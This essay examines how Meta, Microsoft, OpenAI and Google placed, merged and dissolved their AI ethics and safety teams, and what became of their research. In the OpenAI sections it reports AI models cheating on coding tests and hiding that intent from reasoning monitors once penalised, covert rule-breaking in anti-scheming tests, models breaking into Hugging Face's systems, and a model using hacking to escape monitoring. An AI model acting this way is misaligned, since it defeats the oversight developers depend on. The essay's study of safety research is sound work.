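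Early involvement also made fixes easier. Interviewees told Ali and colleagues that they had good experiences reviewing products that were still ideas, when their suggestions could shape the whole design. The same suggestions caused delays and resentment when they came near a launch deadline, after the model had been trained. Gabriel, an ethics specialist, thought that very early engagement would remove most of the anger.

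Some of these fixes reached many users. Ethics teams built filters for harmful content that any product group in the company could use, and added fairness measurements to engineers' existing tools so that the checks ran by default. During periods of public unrest, an engineer working on misinformation developed a way to distinguish between types of sensitive content, which grew into a broader project after the crisis. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the product team refused to restrict a feature it wanted to sell but accepted the ethics team's more cautious advice on other parts of the system. These changes did more for users than a separate unit would have done by publishing a damning report that changed nothing.

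Some interviewees also thought product managers should have the final say. They saw their job as explaining the risks, and accepted that someone else had to weigh those risks against cost and usefulness. Others believed reliable, inoffensive models were better products. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, avoided words like "fairness" and told product teams she was there to help them build something better. Product managers might not even know that a remote unit exists. When Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company.

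These are good reasons to give safety staff early information and regular contact with product teams, but they don't settle whom the staff should report to. Ethics work changed releases most reliably at companies where reviews were compulsory and senior leaders backed them. Reviewers could require essential changes before a launch, and executives sometimes read the documents closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked. An independent safety unit could have the same powers, though it would probably have less of the informal contact that interviewees valued highly.

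### Why Facebook's team worked on bias

Facebook's Responsible AI team was at first unusually free to choose its work. In 2018, a scandal broke over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, then asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a director of AI who had helped build its advert-targeting systems, to start a team to study how the company's algorithms affected society. According to the journalist Karen Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, the team was central and Quiñonero could choose its projects within that area. In its early meetings, the team discussed software that would detect comments with extreme views and hide them unless a reader chose to see them.

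The team had little money until that September. Donald Trump and other Republicans had accused Facebook of suppressing conservative posts, and on 20 September Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, met Quiñonero for the first time since the team was formed. Zuckerberg wanted to know how to remove bias from the models that moderate content. Bias became the team's top priority, and the team grew. It built Fairness Flow, a tool that engineers can use to compare a model's accuracy for different groups, for example whether speech recognition is equally accurate for different accents. The team never received a mandate to change the recommendation systems that helped spread misinformation and extreme content.

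Hao attributed this choice to Facebook's pursuit of growth. Work on bias could help the company avoid regulation, whereas limiting misinformation would have meant showing people less of the content that kept them on the site. A former researcher at the company told her that leaders hesitated over anything that reduced engagement. Because reviews and pay depended on completing projects, employees learned to drop the ones that met resistance.

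Facebook denied that it had worked on bias to protect growth or because it expected regulation, and said it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do". There were other reasons to study bias: academic interest was growing fast, and one of the team's founding members had arrived with an early tool for measuring it before Zuckerberg's meeting. Hao has strong evidence of who set the priority and when, but her account of the motive is partly inference.

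The team's place in the company does little to explain what happened, because it was a central team outside the product groups. Conversely, a task force formed in 2017 by the chief product officer, Chris Cox, took up one of the hardest problems, whether Facebook's pursuit of engagement was making users more politically polarised. It found a correlation and proposed changes, some of which it acknowledged were "antigrowth". Most of the changes were never adopted, and the task force disbanded.

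This work was no safer under a corporate policy team. Joel Kaplan, the head of global policy, had staff who checked whether models for detecting misinformation affected conservatives more than liberals. The former researcher told Hao that Kaplan's staff had blocked a model that was noticeably reducing the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. Under the Responsible AI team's guidance, by contrast, a fair model would flag more posts from whichever side posted more misinformation. But product teams did not have to follow the guidance or even use the tool. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied that the team had a pattern of weakening such measures.

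Quiñonero told Hao that his team couldn't study everything and that misinformation was a job for other teams. A Facebook spokesperson likewise said that various expert teams handled it in their own parts of the platform. This is the usual argument for embedding, but Hao found no team with a mandate to limit misinformation by changing the recommendation systems. Schroepfer had earlier made the opposite argument to her, that a new and poorly defined problem needs a dedicated team and that a central team remains necessary even after product teams take on more of the work.

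### What Microsoft lost when it closed its central team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team was part of the company's AI organisation and helped product designers apply Microsoft's responsible AI principles. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 employees, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that a reorganisation in October 2022 cut the team to about seven people, and that Microsoft closed it on 6 March 2023. The closure was part of 10,000 layoffs across the company.

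Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, explained the October reorganisation. He said the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed", so most of the team would move to other parts of the organisation. An employee asked him to reconsider. He refused, but said the team was "evolving" because more of its work would now happen inside the product teams.

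Microsoft could make a reasonable case for this. Most of the team moved within the company in October and kept their jobs. *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) reported the company's argument that its product teams now had people accountable for applying its AI principles. The Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, also remained in place.

Former members thought the rules were of limited use without people to interpret them. One said that colleagues read the principles and did not know how to apply them, so the team showed them how and wrote rules where none existed. The team also invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do. Team members said executives lost interest in this kind of long-term thinking as they tried to release AI tools faster than their competitors. The people who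 moved may have continued this work in their new teams, but nobody now had the job of doing it for all of those teams.

In its last year, the team worked on the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products. It warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could imitate living artists almost perfectly if a user typed an artist's name. The team proposed blocking such names and creating a marketplace for the artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

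The memo was partly about artists' livelihoods, but it also described the problem as a danger to Microsoft's brand. People interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues often made the same kind of argument to win over product teams. Several months before it closed, the team had identified the problem and proposed solutions from inside the AI organisation. Other people decided what to ship, and the October reorganisation changed who would be there to look for later problems.

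### Meta spreads its ethics staff across the company

Meta moved its Responsible AI team twice in less than two years. In June 2022, Meta (2022) announced a "decentralized organizational structure" for AI. Most of the teams that used AI to improve Meta's apps moved to product engineering, but Responsible AI joined the Social Impact team. Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) reports that the aim was to spread AI throughout the company so that it was not confined to research units. Jerome Pesenti, who had run the AI organisation and helped to design the new structure, left that month.

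Another group, Responsible Innovation, had advised product teams on a wide range of possible harms to society. Meta dissolved it that September while it was cutting costs across the company (Fortune, 2022).

Meanwhile, Responsible AI was doing more work on legal compliance. Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, summarising a Business Insider investigation, reports that the team had 30 people in 2020, nearly 40 at its peak and about 25 by autumn 2023. One insider said its new purpose was to make sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti said the shift had begun in 2022 under the team's engineering lead, Esteban Arcaute, and called it reasonable, though not everyone had welcomed it. The team also published more than 20 "system cards", which explain how Facebook and Instagram recommend content.

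Work done under legal pressure could still be useful. US housing officials had accused Facebook of letting its algorithms use characteristics such as race to decide who saw housing adverts. Meta's *Responsible AI*, an account of the company's work in 2022, describes a machine-learning method for distributing adverts more evenly between demographic groups. Meta had brought together engineers, researchers, product staff and civil rights specialists to work on the problem. Supporters of working close to product would expect this sort of practical repair, and it concerned a harm that people were already suffering.

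In November 2023, Meta broke up what remained of the team. Some members went to the generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure, according to ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well*. A spokesperson said the aim was to bring staff "closer to the development of core products and technologies". Weeks earlier, Meta (2023) had said in its submission to the UK's AI Safety Summit that it continued to invest in the Responsible AI team. Michael Bennett, who leads work on responsible AI at Northeastern University, told TechTarget that the change might be a strategic redistribution, but that the team also may not have contributed enough to revenue.

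The team had turned towards compliance about a year before its members joined the generative AI group in 2023, so that move cannot have caused the change. A more likely cause is the earlier reorganisation, the new leadership or the threat of lawsuits, all of which came at around the same time at Meta. The move may still have had its own effect, if former members gave up work on fairness for whatever the next chatbot release required.

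Meta soon reorganized their new division. In May 2025, Cox split the company's AI staff into a products team and AGI Foundations, which was responsible for the Llama models, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). He wanted to speed up product development and give each group more control over its own work. Any ethics staff still in the generative AI group would have had to build relationships with colleagues again, much as James did during his internship.

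Meta still reviews new products for privacy, safety and security risks before launch. Its *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) reports tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in forms before each review could start, and Meta now gives some of this work to AI. That could leave reviewers more time for difficult cases. It could equally let Meta employ fewer reviewers, who would then have less time to look for problems that are not on the form.

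In June 2026, Meta also recruited outside specialists from Virtue AI, a safety start-up, including the founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속* (전, 2026) reports that Meta said it needed reliable systems as it served billions of users and developed more advanced AI agents. Little more than three months later, Meta let the recruits go. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" and blamed clashing work styles. He added that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's main AI division, was still working on safety, alignment and frontier risk. The clash might have been over which problems to study, or only over how quickly to study them. Either way, the new staff had barely had time to start a long-term project.

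## What changed at OpenAI as safety teams were separated and merged?

Meta's reorganisations mostly moved people who worked on fairness and legal compliance. OpenAI is a more direct test of what happens to long-term alignment research. It gave that research its own team in July 2023 and merged the team into its wider research division ten months later. Some of the researchers stayed and kept publishing, so we can compare their work before and after the move.

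### Three teams instead of one

Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023, and the company gave up looking for a successor. The Verge's *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) lists the three teams that took over. Safety Systems worked on reducing near-term risks so that models could be released safely, Preparedness evaluated models for dangerous capabilities, and Superalignment did long-term research on aligning AI that surpasses humans. Each kind of work now had its own staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of incentives supports a similar separation when the results of one task are much easier to measure than those of another.

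Superalignment grew out of an older alignment team under Jan Leike. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), that team aimed to train AI systems with human feedback, to train them to help people evaluate AI, and to train them to do alignment research. OpenAI had already used human feedback to train ChatGPT, using people's judgements of which replies were better. Most of the team followed Leike into Superalignment, which he led with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. The new team prioritized training AI to do alignment research. The Decoder reported that the team wanted to build an "automated alignment researcher" about as capable as a human one, and to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years.

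In an interview that summer, Leike said he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people. He thought the problem to solve was aligning the next generation of models, which is much easier. So even OpenAI's most forward-looking team planned to work one generation at a time, and it needed the company's best current models for its experiments.

The team's best-known paper is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner and colleagues (2023). They wanted to know what happens when people have to supervise an AI system that understands a task better than they do. No such system existed, so they used a small model in place of the people. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on a task, had it label new examples, and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the wrong ones. They then compared the result with a GPT-4 trained on correct labels.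 For example, if the small model scored 60 per cent, GPT-4 trained on its labels scored 75 and GPT-4 trained on correct labels scored 90, then GPT-4 would have recovered half of the gap between 60 and 90 despite learning from the small model's labels.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between its weaker teacher and its own full ability. When the researchers trained it to favour its own confident answers over its teacher's, it recovered nearly 80 per cent. The method worked much less well for predicting which ChatGPT replies people would prefer, the task closest to OpenAI's product. This was long-term research, since no release depended on the results and the question will matter most once models outperform their supervisors.

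### The promise of 20 per cent

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got that share. The team received far less, from the ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter.

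One of them said that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20 per cent. The table compares three readings this person mentioned. The first two columns of figures show the team's share of the July 2023 amount. The last shows its share of everything OpenAI would have in the fourth year if, for illustration, the company started with the July 2023 amount and doubled it every year.

| Reading of the promise | First year | Fourth year | Share of all computing power in the fourth year |
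|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% a year for three years, then the remaining 17% | 1% | 17% | 2.1% |

Under the third reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years and still kept its promise, and Superalignment lasted less than one year. Fortune's sources agree that the team never had anything close to 20 per cent. This shows that the promise gave the team little to rely on when it planned a long experiment, though it doesn't alone prove that OpenAI broke the promise on every reading.

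Superalignment competed every quarter for computing power with the people training OpenAI's next models, even though it had a clear purpose, its own name and the chief scientist as one of its leaders. With a leader that senior, the team's reporting line can't have been the problem.

### Superalignment joins the rest of research

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved their team and folded the remaining members into its broader research efforts (Fortune, 2024). Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (The Verge, 2024). In the same series of posts, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that OpenAI should spend much more effort preparing for its next generations of models, including on security and monitoring. So he thought the company was neglecting present safety needs as well as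 research on more distant problems.

Other safety researchers were less worried by the merger. Several experts told The Information that OpenAI might have made a mistake by separating Superalignment from the rest of research, partly because a separate team can create an us-versus-them dynamic. People who train models may think of safety as somebody else's job, and safety researchers may not hear about plans until it is too late to change them. One reason for doubt, according to the same article, was that the new structure seemed to put more power directly under the chief executive, Sam Altman.

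Superalignment had always been part of the research organisation, and its members stayed there after the merger. They lost their leaders, their shared programme and a team that could request computing power in its own name. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how working under research differs from working outside it. It is stronger evidence about whether long-term research needs a protected group within a research division.

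The number of people working on safety also fell. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and that only about 16 remained. He didn't think those who left had coordinated: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up". John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic that month. Departures on this scale would cut long-term research nearly in half even if everyone who stayed kept working on the same things. But some people, including Kokotajlo, left before the merger, so the merger can't have caused every departure.

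### What the researchers worked on next

Two of the team's projects came out after it closed. McAleese, Pokorny, Ceron Uribe and colleagues published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* in June 2024, and Kirchner, Chen, Edwards and colleagues published *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* in July. Both papers list Leike as an author, although he had left in May. Sorting OpenAI's papers by publication date would attribute these two to the merged organisation and make the merger look harmless to long-term work. Following each line of research, and the people behind it, over the next year or two is a safer way to judge the merger's effect.

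Research on weak teachers and strong students seems to have largely ended at OpenAI, at least under that name. At least four of the 2023 paper's twelve authors had left by the end of May 2024: Leike, Sutskever, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a follow-up on the same scale. The project to build an automated alignment researcher also lost its team. In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could be used equally for alignment or for making models more capable.

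The work on critics moved into a product. For the 2024 paper, researchers trained a model to find mistakes in code, using examples in which people had inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code and described them. On bugs that had occurred naturally, reviewers preferred the model's criticism to that of human experts 63 per cent of the time. The long-term purpose was to help people supervise AI whose work is too difficult for them to check alone. In December 2025, Maja Trebacz, who co-wrote the paper, and several colleagues described a code reviewer that OpenAI had trained for Codex, its programming tool. It looks for serious errors in code before programmers accept it. Because OpenAI can sell the reviewer, the research no longer depends on managers who care about superintelligence, but the developers also have a reason to concentrate on the mistakes customers notice.

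A third line of research continued with new material. In the July 2024 paper, a large model solved school mathematics problems and a smaller one checked the solutions. The large model learned to write solutions that the small one could follow, which people also found easier to check. Two months later, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, so researchers could now read something close to a model's plans during training.

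In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model that OpenAI was training on programming tasks. The stronger model sometimes cheated, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. GPT-4o caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, compared with 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the stronger model for thoughts about cheating. With enough of this training, it kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to do so.

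The researchers were still asking how a weak supervisor can oversee a strong system, but they now studied the question in a model that OpenAI was developing for use. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao had also worked on the 2023 paper. So had Manas Joglekar, who later co-wrote *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). The method in that paper teaches reasoning models the text of the company's safety rules and trains them to consult the rules before they reply. OpenAI used it in o1 and later models. A year later, Joglekar and another group trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a "confession" about whether it had broken its instructions.

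These three people stayed at OpenAI and moved closer to its production models, so departures can't explain the whole change. Their new managers may have redirected them, but reasoning models would have attracted people interested in supervision wherever they worked, because the models provided a new source of evidence and could fail in some new ways. The merger and the new technology came within four months of each other, and their effects can't be separated using publications alone.

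The merged organisation still worked on subjects that sound speculative. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. They warned that part of the improvement might come from the model detecting that it was being tested. Interpretability research also continued.

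Researchers at OpenAI therefore kept studying long-term questions, but increasingly in models that the company had released or was about to release. That made the experiments more realistic, but it also tied the methods to features of current models that later models may not share, such as readable reasoning. Baker and colleagues showed how ordinary training pressure could remove readable reasoning.

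### Readiness and mission

OpenAI closed two other teams that people often add to the list of its abandoned safety research. Neither did mainly technical alignment work.

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for much more powerful AI. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, and the company divided the team among other departments. When he left, he wrote that no frontier lab, including OpenAI, was ready. According to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and politics, he cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. A colleague who had worked on dangerous-capability evaluations, rules for AI agents and the possible sentience of AI systems left after the team closed, expecting to pursue the mission more effectively elsewhere. OpenAI had apparently been restricting this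 kind of work before it reassigned anyone, so the closure may have reflected existing restrictions as much as it created new ones.

The Mission Alignment team's history is more confusing, partly because of its name. Altman announced the team on 25 September 2024, four months after Superalignment's researchers had joined the wider research division, although TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it Superalignment's successor. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, it had seven staff and existed to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI described the team in more technical terms, saying that it worked to keep the company's systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

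In early 2026, OpenAI disbanded a seven-person team whose job was to ask whether the company was living up to its mission. The staff were given other jobs, and their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" until he left that summer. The closure may be a serious loss, but it doesn't count as a second end of Superalignment, because there is no sign that the team had taken over Superalignment's research programme or its claim to computing power.

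### Preparedness under three heads

The Preparedness team measured whether models could help cause catastrophes. Its first head, Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held the post for less than a year before OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning in July 2024. The company called this a bigger role in research, but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that it looked far less prominent than his old job. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person with a safety role "who was empowered at all". He still did some safety research after the move, and co-wrote the paper on monitoring reasoning models.

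His successor was Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led the Responsible AI team at Facebook. In spring 2025, he gave up the post and became what he called an intern on a team that applies AI to healthcare. OpenAI told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, including those responsible for capabilities, evaluations and mitigations. Decisions about risk went to the Safety Advisory Group, whose leadership changes every year. Sandhini Agarwal led it at the time.

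OpenAI also changed its safety testing around the same time. The Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that a new version of its Preparedness Framework no longer included an earlier promise to test models after extra training in dangerous subjects such as bioengineering. Such tests can reveal abilities that a determined person might draw out of a model but that don't appear in tests of the finished product. The new framework also dropped persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks most closely.

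An organisation theorist might expect shorter tests and changes in which risks are tracked when a team loses its leader and its work spreads across other groups. But OpenAI was also under pressure to release models faster, which could have shortened the tests under any structure. A spokesperson denied that its practices had become less rigorous. OpenAI set the risks it would track in a company-wide policy, which a separate Preparedness team would probably have had to follow too.

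OpenAI then re-established the post of head of preparedness. In December 2025, it advertised for someone to model threats, run capability evaluations and set risk thresholds, SiliconANGLE reported. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February 2026 and led the team for about five months.

### The merger under Mia Glaese

Press reports in March 2026 said that OpenAI was moving its safety organisation into research. In July, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo obtained by Wired's Maxwell Zeff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head and reported to Glaese.

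Chen argued that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner after training, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". If a new model finishes training every few weeks, a safety team that waits for the finished version has little time to do more than test it. A team that works with the people training the model can ask for changes while they are still easy to make. Chen also said that safety would have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed had asked their own companies for something very similar.

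An episode that OpenAI described that month illustrates the advantage. Staff had been using a new model internally for long tasks, and it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and began to monitor whole tasks instead of single steps. It then restored limited access. People who only saw a model shortly before launch could hardly have done this. But the account appeared on 20 July, within weeks of Chen's memo, so most of the work must have come before the merger. The episode is evidence for close contact between safety staff and developers, which OpenAI evidently had under the previous arrangement too.

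One criticism of the merger, noted by TNW, is that safety staff who answer to research managers are less independent, and will find it harder to hold up or stop a launch, than staff with their own reporting line. Jain would have to take a dispute about a training run to Glaese, who is responsible for both research and safety and would have to settle any conflict between them before anyone outside the division heard of it. A separate head of safety could take the same dispute directly to the chief executive.

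How much this matters depends partly on who holds the position. Glaese co-wrote the papers on deliberative alignment, confessions and anti-scheming training, so she probably has more of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over the teams' agenda than a product executive would. She could use it to protect long-term research from managers who see no use in it. But the research closest to her own interests, much of it on production models, could also crowd out the rest. A successor might use the same authority differently.

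OpenAI made the change when it had just released GPT-5.6, which it said showed more worrying misaligned behaviour than earlier models, and its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation at the time. Agarwal also left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August. If long-term projects stalled that summer, the emergency and the loss of experienced leaders would be at least as likely a cause as the new reporting line.

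### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). TNW added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

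The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Both accept that senior people in existing teams now hold responsibility for the separate risks, and neither says the evaluations stopped. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but now studies what happens if AI systems improve themselves. The dispute is about whether specialists with the same boss are still a team. This matters less than it might have, because OpenAI had already spread preparedness work across several teams in 2025.

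Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the change as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. A biologist who works daily with the people building safeguards against biological misuse can help fix a weakness as soon as she finds it. TNW, though critical of the change, pointed out that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed without being acted on, and that many security departments have moved their specialists closer to the engineers for this reason.

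TNW, however, argued that no single team now sees all the risks together. Some dangers involve more than one specialty. For example, a model that is good at hacking might use that skill to escape monitoring, which concerns both cybersecurity and self-improvement. Jain could connect the two, but she also runs other safety teams. A named team with its own head is also easier to hold responsible, because regulators and colleagues know whom to ask if it approves a dangerous model.

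Later events don't support the most pessimistic reading, because OpenAI could still reach unwelcome findings and act on them under the merged structure. In early August, it slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking ability. In September, it gave Astra the company's first "Critical" rating, under the same Preparedness Framework that the team had run, and later that month it held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety staff's concerns. But OpenAI made all three decisions while politicians and journalists were watching it closely after the break-in at Hugging Face, so they are a poor guide to what it would do under less scrutiny.

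These decisions also all concern models that were about to be used, so we can't tell from them whether anyone at OpenAI still had time for research unrelated to a release.

### Firings and outside assessors

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that OpenAI accused them of a breach of trust and said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety.

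Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the outside organisation OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that talking to METR was part of his job and that nobody gave him more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not say what the three had disclosed, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right.

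The dismissals could affect which research people choose, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper by researchers from many organisations, which argued that developers should try to preserve readable reasoning in future models. No single company can achieve this if its competitors train their models differently, so the work requires talking to outsiders. The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about their dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly. Colleagues who are unsure what they may share could reasonably choose projects that they can finish without talking to outsiders, whether they report to research, to product or to the chief executive.

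The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. The protocols for the four groups of assessors that OpenAI announced in November include rules for talking with employees, settling disputes and publishing. These arrangements could restore some of the independence that critics think the July merger took away, but the assessors mostly examine models and safeguards that OpenAI has already built, and they don't decide what its own researchers study next.

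OpenAI's public safety announcements that autumn dealt mainly with current systems. Its *Safety* page lists nine items dated between 7 October and 9 November, including updates on particular models, new protections for teenagers, a report on disrupted influence or fraud operations that used false fronts, and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. The item closest to long-term alignment describes how the company detects misalignment in its frontier models. A news page tends to feature work that affects the public, and OpenAI lists research separately, so the balance of work inside the company could be quite different.

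## What changed at Google as safety teams moved?

OpenAI's reorganisations mostly moved safety staff closer to the people who train its models, while Google's have moved them in both directions. In 2024, Google brought its responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds its Gemini models. In August 2026, news broke that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave the laboratory for the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Google DeepMind's main team for long-term alignment research stayed in the laboratory throughout, but its priorities also shifted, so some changes that look like effects of a move can happen without one.

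### The dispute over a paper on language models

In 2020, Google's Ethical AI group belonged to Google Research, the company's main research division. Its leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, were known for finding and documenting how AI systems fail. Gebru, for example, had co-written a study showing that commercial face-analysis programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. As a research group, Ethical AI could start a project without first persuading a product team. Few of the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had that freedom.

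That autumn, Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They argued that ever larger language models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudices from more text than anyone could check, and could mislead people by writing fluently without understanding. Google was already using a language model in its search engine. Executives asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She replied with conditions for staying, and her managers told her they accepted her resignation, which she says she never offered.

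Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had arrived too late for proper review and ignored recent work on reducing energy use and bias. A journal referee might have made the same objections, but would normally have asked for revisions. In February 2021, Google also fired Mitchell, accusing her of copying confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. On the day of Mitchell's dismissal, Dean apologised to staff for how the company had handled Gebru's exit and announced new policies.

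The group was independent of Google's product divisions, but not of the people who developed the company's language models. Dean was responsible for both the models and the group that criticized them, and the group's position did not allow it to publish over his objection.

The dispute was about publishing a finished paper, so it doesn't directly show that managers chose the group's topics. A rule Google introduced earlier in 2020 is better evidence. Reuters reported that researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up sensitive subjects, such as analysing faces or categorising people by race, gender or politics. Such a rule can discourage researchers from starting a project, whoever their manager is. The group also lost both its leaders within three months, which alone would probably have changed its work.

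### One leader for Gemini's safety and for AGI

In April 2023, Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind, a London laboratory that it had bought in 2014. Fortune (2023) reported that Responsible AI work would instead continue in Google Research, now under James Manyika, the senior vice-president for technology and society. So Google's fairness researchers were in a different division from its most capable models.

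DeepMind had two teams for long-term alignment before the merger. According to a recruitment notice it published then, the Alignment team studied how to prevent an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment team aimed to make very capable systems do what people want even when people can't easily tell whether the systems have done so, for instance because a human checker would miss a subtle error in an answer.

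In February 2024, Google DeepMind brought this research and the safety training of Gemini together in an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who had worked on self-driving cars at Waymo, led it. Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms* mentions harmful medical advice and the amplification of bias among the problems the organisation would tackle, alongside AGI safety. OpenAI, by contrast, had divided similar work among three teams by the end of 2023.

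A single leader can help the two kinds of work inform each other. Someone who studies how supervisors miss subtle errors can try a new method on Gemini's answers, and the people training Gemini can explain where it fails. But the same leader can reassign long-term researchers when the current product has problems. Dragan faced that temptation immediately, because in the same month Google suspended Gemini's ability to draw people after it produced historically absurd pictures, including racially diverse Nazi soldiers.

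Dragan's organisation reduced this risk by keeping separate teams. Gemini Safety handled current models, while the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) took over the research of the two older teams. This is close to the separation that works best in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. In August 2024, ASAT reported that it had grown by 39 per cent the year before and by 37 per cent so far that year, so the new arrangement hadn't deprived it of staff.

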